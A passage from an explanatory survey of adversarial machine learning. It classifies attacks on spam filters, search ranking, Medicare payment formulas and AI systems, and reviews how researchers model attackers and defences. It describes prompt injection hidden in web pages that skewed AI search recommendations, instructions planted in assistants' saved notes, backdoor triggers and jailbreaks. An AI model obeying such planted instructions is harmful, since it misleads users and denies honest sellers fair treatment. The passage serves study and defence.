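| Padding spam with good words | Sales | New messages | Integrity | Either |
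| Voting "not spam" on spam | Sales | Training labels | Integrity | Indiscriminate |
| Dictionary attack | Getting the user to turn off the filter | Training mail | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Focused attack | A contract | Training mail | Availability | Targeted |
| Planting a trigger in a language model | None known | Training documents | Integrity | Targeted |
| Link farm | Visits | Pages and links | Integrity | Targeted |
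| Renting a site's reputation | Visits | Where a page appears | Integrity | Targeted |
| Bad links or ratings for someone else | Pushing the victim down | Links or ratings | Availability | Targeted |
| Planting a claim for an answering system | Sales | Pages the system reads | Integrity | Targeted |
| Hiding an instruction to the model | Sales | Pages the system reads | Integrity, and availability for rivals | Targeted |
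| Saving an instruction in an assistant's notes | Sales | The notes | Integrity | Indiscriminate |
| Linking records to names | Facts about applicants | None | Privacy | Either |
| Membership inference or model inversion | Facts about applicants | Queries | Privacy | Targeted |
| Extracting training text | Private or valuable text | Queries | Privacy | Either |
| Reporting unsupported diagnoses | Higher payments | Members' records | Integrity | Indiscriminate |
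| Recording true diagnoses more fully | Higher payments | Members' records | Unclear | Indiscriminate |
| Enrolling people who cost less than predicted | Profit per member | Who is in the pool | Unclear | Indiscriminate |
| Rewording a note or altering a medical image | Payment or treatment | The note or image | Integrity | Targeted |
| Filling an attic with unread books | A school place | An applicant's features | Integrity | Targeted |

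Only four of the 19 attacks clearly involve training data. There is good evidence that attackers have used one of these, false "not spam" votes, on a large scale. Researchers demonstrated the other three. Most of the attacks known to have been carried out for money change the inputs a system receives in use, which are usually easier to reach than its training data.

### Cases that fit badly

A publisher who builds a link farm changes the pages that PageRank scores without changing its formula, which makes the farm an evasion attack, like padding. However, a page's score depends on links from the whole web, so the farm is also part of the data used to score every other page, and in that respect it looks like poisoning. A padded message doesn't change how a trained filter scores other mail, but adding an isolated farm of 1,001 pages to a web of a million lowers the score of every page outside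 it by about 0.1%, because the random surfer now spends some time on the farm.

Treating the farm as poisoning is more useful for choosing a defence. Counting each domain as one voter limits how much data one publisher can contribute, and Bursztein recommends the same kind of limit for a mail filter's training data. When a search engine also trains a classifier on labelled websites, a farm can evade the current classifier and, if somebody labels it as honest, poison the next one.

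Matching Ruth Adler's hospital visit to a list of voters doesn't involve a learned system, so there is no learning algorithm to choose and no decision to get wrong. It also falls outside Huang and colleagues' definition of a privacy violation, which is obtaining information from a learner. The game could still work if the defender chose a method of publishing data, such as grouping records or adding noise. But it would then cover every kind of disclosure, including many that have nothing to do with machine learning. Newer linkage attacks do use a learned system, but it belongs to the attacker. When Lermen and colleagues used a language model to identify forum users, the model worked as they intended.

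When a system answers questions in prose, the users who ask them are not the attackers. A publisher who plants a page changes neither the question nor the model's training data. The page becomes part of the input whenever the system retrieves it, so one article can affect thousands of answers. This attack needs no retraining, like evasion, but it continues to affect other people's questions after the attacker has finished, as poisoning does. The false article about hot dogs took effect within a day. The buttons that Microsoft found fit either category even less well, because they change an assistant's notes about one user.

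It is unclear whether diagnosis coding involves any violation. In the earlier example, in which an insurer recorded every case of vascular disease, Medicare paid the right amount for the 200 people who had it. For each of the other 800, it paid $450 more than their care cost, which accounts for the whole overpayment of $360,000. An auditor would find no false records, and the only wrong payments would be for members whose records the insurer had not changed.

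If Medicare only needs each diagnosis to be true, nothing has gone wrong, but if it needs the total payment to match the cost of care, the insurer has caused an integrity violation that is invisible in any single record. The insurer's place on the influence axis would also change if the government fitted the formula to private insurers' own records, because the same coding would then influence training.

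Enrolling people who cost less than the formula predicts fits the exploratory game better than it fits the taxonomy's axes. The insurer affects the distribution of people the formula applies to, and the attacker's move in that game is to choose that distribution, P_E.

### Are the axes independent?

In practice, an attacker's position on one axis often limits their choices on another, although Barreno and colleagues say that the three axes operate independently. For example, to poison a filter so that it passes spam, the attacker usually needs users to label attack messages as legitimate. Huang and colleagues thought this unrealistic for a personal filter, because people have no reason to mislabel their own mail. Poisoning attacks on such a filter are therefore mostly attacks on availability, while evasion attacks are mostly attacks on integrity.

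The axes can still be independent as definitions, even if some combinations are rare. The rare ones are worth keeping on the list because attackers may use them later. Huang and colleagues noted that webmail was different, since some of its users might be malicious, and left that threat to future work. Spammers later carried out one of these rare combinations, a causative integrity attack, by marking their own messages on Gmail as "not spam".

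Exploratory attacks on availability are a harder problem for the scheme. The 2006 grid has only one example for the two classes, and Barreno and colleagues conceded in 2010 that such attacks on learners were not common. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but can't influence training has better options, such as an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system with traffic. Their example supports this. When replies to forged spam fill the victim's inbox, the filter is right to deliver them because they aren't spam, and the attack would work just as well on someone with no filter.

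Two other examples in the paper do exploit the defending system. If a security system blocks any computer that sends hostile traffic, an attacker can get a legitimate computer blocked by sending hostile traffic that appears to come from it. A filter takes much longer to look for advertisements in pictures than in text, so an attacker can delay everyone's mail by sending many pictures.

AI search has since provided better examples. Hidden instructions made Bing Copilot recommend rival cameras less often and made Perplexity refuse to recommend anything. Both attacks denied honest sellers recommendations without changing any training data.

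### What the axes leave out

Two attacks in the same class can have very different prospects. If Storm's owners and a spammer who pays the retail price sent the same padded message past the same filter, both attacks would be classified the same way, but only the owners would profit. The axes also leave out what the attacker knows, although a spammer who gets feedback needs far fewer good words.

Barreno and colleagues discuss incentives and knowledge as parts of the threat model, separate from the axes. Keeping them separate is reasonable, because adding three levels of knowledge and two of cost would turn 12 classes into 72, most of them without a known example. The classes list possible attacks, and a designer needs other evidence to decide which are likely.

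Researchers risk filling an empty class with an attack that nobody would pay for. The dictionary attack partly fits this description, since it exposed a real weakness in SpamBayes but no single spammer had much reason to pay for it.

### The NIST taxonomy of 2025

The most official successor to the Berkeley scheme is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary technical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has the same main title as Huang and colleagues' paper and replaces an edition from 2024.

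The new taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, the property the attacker wants to violate, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive systems, such as filters and payment formulas, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots.

| Berkeley scheme | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Causative or exploratory | Attack during training or after deployment |
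| Integrity, availability or privacy | The same three, plus misuse for generative systems |
| Targeted or indiscriminate | No separate axis, but some attack types have "targeted" in their name |
| Capabilities and knowledge described in the threat model | Both form part of the classification |

Some of the older terms have changed meaning. In the NIST taxonomy, an availability attack disrupts other people's access to a system, and an integrity attack makes the system produce the result the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning attacks on availability typically damage a model's performance on everything, while targeted poisoning violates integrity. The contractor who poisons a filter to stop one bid would therefore be attacking its integrity, but Barreno and colleagues used the same attack in 2010 as their main example of a targeted attack on availability. Studies of "availability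 attacks" from the two periods may therefore be about different things.

The privacy category now also includes model extraction, in which the attacker sends queries to work out a model's parameters or build a copy that behaves in much the same way. The victim is the company that owns the model, and the attacker may learn nothing about the people in the training data.

Vassilev and colleagues also describe energy-latency attacks, which belong in the class that was nearly empty. These attacks target availability and require only the ability to send queries. The attacker looks for inputs that make a model use far more time or computation than usual, much as the pictures in the 2010 example slow down a spam filter.

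For generative systems, the main new violation is misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around restrictions set by the system's owner. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to give harmful instructions it would normally refuse. A separate category makes sense because the attacker is often the system's own user and the restrictions protect outsiders, though misuse could also be called a failure of integrity, since the system no longer does what its owner intended. The same technique can serve several purposes, and the taxonomy lists prompt injection under all four violations.

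The taxonomy also adds resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read while answering. This makes pages written for AI search much easier to classify, because the attacker no longer has to control the training data or the user's question. The taxonomy links resource control to indirect prompt injection, which fits a hidden instruction well but fits the hot dog article less well, because the article contained a false claim and no instruction.

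The other awkward cases still don't fit. The definition of a privacy violation for predictive systems still requires information to leak from such a system, so matching two tables by hand does not qualify. An insurer whose records are true has no obvious place either. The broader list of capabilities doesn't always help with older attacks. The red herring attack requires control of both training data and later inputs, though Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that do. They also list Kearns and Li's 1988 work as an early example of evasion, but that work concerns errors in training data, and Barreno and colleagues put its later version under causative attacks.

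The taxonomy includes attackers' knowledge but still omits what they earn or spend. One study that Vassilev and colleagues cite suggests why this matters. Researchers examined 4,600 cases in which a commercial detector was unsure whether a page was phishing, meaning that it imitated a real site to steal passwords. They found 100 images that attackers had altered to fool the detector. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, rather than the mathematical optimisation that much of the research literature is about. The taxonomy classes both approaches as evasion, even though blurring an image costs an attacker almost nothing.

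NIST does not appear to have published a later edition by November 2026. Its January slides, *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), still list the 2025 edition among NIST's work on AI security. They also list the lack of a common taxonomy among the problems raised in working sessions on AI and cybersecurity, though those sessions covered much more than attacks on learned systems. NIST's web page for the 2025 edition mentions corrections, including one to the index of attacks that NIST plans to make in a future revision.

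## How much knowledge and power to grant the attacker

A designer can't work out from a list of possible attacks how strong an attacker to test a defence against. A filter may stop a spammer who has to guess which words it treats as good but fail against one who has seen its weights, so the result of a test depends on what the designer assumes about the attacker.

### What the attacker knows and can change

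An attacker may know the learning algorithm, the features and the training data, and may get feedback on what they try. Their capability includes what they can change, how far they can change it, and what they must spend or give up to do so. The table describes a typical spammer, a publisher who wants a higher rank, and a private Medicare insurer.

| | Spammer | Publisher | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
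| Algorithm | Known for open-source filters, a guess for others | The general idea, such as PageRank | Known, because Medicare publishes the formula |
| Features | Words, and some facts about the sender | Words and links, among many others | All of them |
| Training data | Similar mail, but not the filter's own | The public web, but not the search engine's labels | The source, traditional Medicare |
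| Feedback | Whether a test message arrives | The page's position | The payment for each member |
| Can change | Text and sending address | Its own pages, and links it makes or buys | Which diagnoses it reports and whom it attracts |
| Main cost | Lost sales | Domains, links and possible penalties | Staff, audits and lawsuits |

The insurer knows most about the system it faces, since Medicare could hardly keep secret how it calculates payments.

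Researchers call an attacker who knows everything about a model "white-box" and one who can only send inputs and see the results "black-box". *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) places most real attackers in between. The labels are also imprecise. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues quote one paper in which a white-box attacker has the training data and another in which it doesn't.

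How much an attacker can change depends on what they need to preserve. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match. The stream has to stay watchable, but the viewers want it to get past the copyright detector and won't mind a cropped picture. A spammer has more freedom, because any message that delivers the advertisement will do. A thief who holds a fake face up to a stolen phone doesn't need to preserve anything.

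### Why assume a strong attacker?

One reason to assume that the attacker knows a lot about the system is that secrets leak. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. The Berkeley researchers apply his principle to learned systems by assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm and something about the training data.

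A learned filter has nothing quite like a cryptographic key, which can be replaced at once if it leaks. Retraining the filter on much the same mail will produce much the same weights. Attackers may not even need leaked weights, since Lowd and Meek found words that filters associate with legitimate mail just by sending test messages.

Attackers also adapt to defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and got around seven of them. Some defences had blocked only the standard method of attack, leaving the classifier open to others. The attackers were researchers, so the result shows that adaptation is possible, but not how soon a criminal would make the effort.

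The last premise is that underestimating an attacker does more harm than overestimating one. A designer who underestimates may find out only after release, when repairs are expensive and users have lost trust. The Berkeley researchers therefore recommend conservative design, which means not assuming limits on the attacker without good reason. This premise is the weakest of the three, because an overestimate burdens the defender every day, while the attack may never come.

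### What the assumption costs

The Berkeley researchers warn that studying an attacker with no limits reveals little. If a spammer could send any text from any address, including a friend's, every filter would fail and the test couldn't show which was better. They prefer to measure how the damage grows with the attacker's power. For example, they tested their focused attack with the attacker guessing different shares of the target's words.

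Defences can also make a system worse at its ordinary work. The Berkeley researchers built a network traffic monitor that roughly halved the success of poisoning attacks but was less effective than the original monitor when nobody had poisoned the data.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by A and lowers it on attacks by B. If attacks make up a share p of all inputs, the defence reduces the total number of errors when

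p × B > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + B)

If a defense raises ordinary errors by 3 percentage points and lowers errors under attack by 40, it reduces total errors only when attacks make up more than 3/43, or about 7%, of inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison of image classifiers in which the break-even share for one defended model was 7.1%. Another defended model was never the best choice, however common attacks were.

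Spam often makes up most of a day's mail, so a spam filter could easily pass this test if most spammers used the attack in question. But the formula counts all errors equally. If the extra errors are legitimate emails that get blocked, the defence has to stop much more spam to be worth using.

### A filter that expects disguises

Dalvi and colleagues' game of 2004 gives the attacker complete knowledge of the filter and limits them only by cost. It has three steps:

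1. The defender trains a naive Bayes filter on mail that nobody has disguised.
2. For each spam message the filter would block, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that gets it through. They make the changes if these cost less than a delivered message is worth.
3. The defender works out what the spammer will do and adjusts the filter.

In the second step, suppose the spammer has to lower a message's score by 2.9 to get it through and has these options:

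| Change | Lowers the score by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add "agenda" | 1.0 | 1 |
| Add "minutes" | 1.2 | 1 |
| Replace "free" with "complimentary" | 1.8 | 2 |
| Delete "free" | 2.1 | 5 |

The lowest-cost solution is to add "minutes" and replace "free", which lowers the score by 3.0 at a cost of 3. Adding both words has a cost of only 2 but doesn't lower the score enough. When there are many possible changes, finding the exact minimum cost can take too long, but Dalvi and colleagues give a method that rounds the scores and gets as close to that minimum as desired.

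In the third step, the filter asks which spam messages the spammer would have turned into the one it has received. If x′ is the message received, the filter replaces the ordinary probability of seeing it in spam with

P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would send as x′

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and a particular message makes up 10 in every 100,000 legitimate messages and 1 in every 100,000 undisguised spam messages. An ordinary filter gives odds of 10 to 1 that the message is legitimate. If the spam that a spammer would disguise as this message makes up another 50 in every 100,000, the new filter gives odds of 51 to 10 that it is spam.

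The same reasoning can keep legitimate mail from being blocked. If a message looks like spam but a spammer could easily have disguised it, the filter classifies it as legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it. The filter therefore does worse if spammers don't disguise their messages, since it lets some of that spam through.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word added or replaced. In another version, the penalty for added words was counted per letter. The table gives the results when blocking a legitimate message was counted as ten times as bad as missing spam.

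| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter: spam missed / legitimate blocked | Adjusted filter: spam missed / legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 / 2 | |
| Adding words | 481 / 2 | 93 / 0 |
| Adding words, paid by the letter | 477 / 2 | 94 / 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 / 2 | 164 / 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the adjusted filter did about as well as if no words had been added. Synonyms were harder to deal with.

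These results make the adjusted filter look better than it is, because the simulated spammer did exactly what the filter's model predicted. The filter was given the spammer's cost for each change and the value of a delivered message. Dalvi and colleagues admit that neither side is likely to know the other's parameters in practice. They thought each could make a rough guess, and left the effect of wrong guesses to future work.

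They also let the two sides keep playing, and the game never settled. Once spammers used a good word heavily, the filter learned to associate it with spam, so the spammers dropped it. When the word became rare in spam, the filter again treated it as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammers went back to it.

### When both sides stop changing

Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, study an attacker who, unlike the spammer in that game, expects the defender to respond. The attacker first decides how to change all their items. The defender sees the changes and trains the best possible classifier. Since the attacker can predict this response, they choose the changes that will earn them the most once that classifier is in use. The result is an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

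An item that gets through earns the attacker 1, minus a for each unit of change. In a simulation where false positives and missed items were equally bad for the defender, an attacker who changed nothing earned an average of 0.19 per item. Changing items could raise this to 0.50 if a was 0, but only to 0.20 if a was 0.2, so even a moderate penalty removed nearly all the benefit of changing them. When false positives were ten times as bad for the defender as missed items, the defender let more through, and the attacker earned an average of 0.61 without changing anything.

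This suggests choosing features that are hard to change, even if they are less accurate at first. Kantarcioglu and colleagues give the example of checking the sender's internet address instead of the words in the message. However, their simulation used six artificial attributes rather than real mail, and each side still knew the other's payoffs. Hardt and colleagues' school admissions game reverses the order, so the school publishes its rule first, but it still needs a good idea of how hard the rule is to game.

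### Do researchers study the attackers who exist?

After about 2013, much of the research moved from spam to images. Researchers found that they could make a neural network mislabel an image with changes too small for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only within a small limit.

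"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no real situation in which an attacker would have to make an undetectable change. A common example was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over is easier, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The paper exempted from this criticism work on spam and malware, where real attackers existed before the research did.

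Attackers who ignore the limits a defence assumes may find the defended system easy to beat. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for a standard collection of handwritten digits by drawing a line across each image at a random angle. The digits stayed readable, but six tries were typically enough to cause an error.

They also pointed out that an attacker can submit ordinary images until the system gets one wrong, which is easier if a defence has raised the ordinary error rate. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this emphasis, arguing that security depends less on how many errors exist than on whether an attacker can find them easily and use them repeatedly.

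Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. In a public database of AI failures, they found no incident where the attacker used gradients, which show how a model's score would respond to a small change in each part of an input. An attacker with access to the model can use gradients to find an effective change without much trial and error.

The phishing pages mentioned earlier, which attackers had cropped or blurred, also come from this work. Apruzzese and colleagues say the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 samples in July 2022. NIST gives 4,600, perhaps because the counts cover different sets. Most of the 9,000 samples were unlike anything in the training data.

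Real systems also give attackers less information and access than many experiments do. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, some of which didn't use machine learning, and the early ones could block anyone who sent large numbers of test messages. The detector responded after a delay, so a spammer might not know which message had caused the response.

Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

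This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones. The phishing sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about. An attack can make a classifier confidently wrong, as the altered photographs of moles did, and the sample would have excluded such a page. Apruzzese and colleagues write "we cannot prove it (yet)" about attackers computing gradients.

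An attacker may also be able to exploit the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that the attacker could follow the same procedure but try random changes and keep the best.

An attack that looks unlikely now can become practical later, as false "not spam" votes on Gmail did. Once someone packages a laboratory method as a tool, others can use it without understanding it. But this argument can justify studying any attack, so a researcher who makes it should say what would have to become cheaper or easier before the attack became practical.

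Some tests with a very strong attacker don't depend on this argument. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a separate reason to run them, which is to measure a system's worst-case behaviour. Gilmer and colleagues also accept such reasons, provided that researchers don't present the results as being about security.

There is little new evidence from 2026 about whether attackers use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks impractical against systems that monitor network traffic, because outsiders can't see the model or freely query it. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for what real attackers do. Microsoft caught companies planting instructions in AI assistants' notes, which is newer evidence but about a different kind of attack. The companies used plain sentences, which supports the view that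 attackers prefer simple methods.

### Guarantees against a limited attacker

Some defences come with a proof, called a certificate, that no change below a certain size can alter the system's decision. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The decision is then safe, with high probability, against any change smaller than

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

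where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of the shares of copies that get the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90% and 10%, r is 0.64. Spread evenly over an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 2% of the brightness range per pixel.

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness certificates can give users a false sense of security. A certificate shows that nearby inputs get the same answer, not that the answer is right. A classifier that calls every message legitimate would have a certificate for every message. An input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, and an attacker who sees the certificates can use them to guide the search for errors. The usual guarantees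 also don't cover changes such as rotating an image.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certificates are a minimum requirement, because a system that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to be safe under larger ones. It adds that certificates end the cycle of defences being proposed and then broken, at least for the attacks they cover, and that they may not have to reduce accuracy. Both papers can be right, because a system can meet a minimum requirement and still be insecure. A certificate that covers changes of up to ten words would limit how a spammer could disguise an existing message, but it would do little against a spammer who writes a new one.

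### Attackers of language models

Limits on the attacker are harder to set when the target is a language model. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on these models with older attacks on images. An image attack succeeds if a small enough change to the image produces the wrong label. A jailbreak may use any text, and it succeeds if the model produces something harmful, a term with no formal definition. Some attempts that succeed by this standard are trivial, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence.

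Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a useless one, as a success for the attacker. A defence can also score well just because its own filter resembles the judge. And companies change their models without notice, so a later researcher may not be able to repeat the test.

Automated searches work less well on text, where people still find better attacks by hand. A defence that survives an automated search may therefore fail against a patient person. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. That power would make most older problems pointless, since anyone who could retrain a spam filter could train it to pass everything.

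Rando and colleagues list prompt injection among the problems that are hard to define, but it is easier to define when the attacker has a specific commercial goal. If a kettle maker hides an instruction on its website, a researcher can count how often the model recommends the maker's kettle with and without the instruction, and no one has to decide what "harmful" means. It is still hard to predict which instructions the maker might try.
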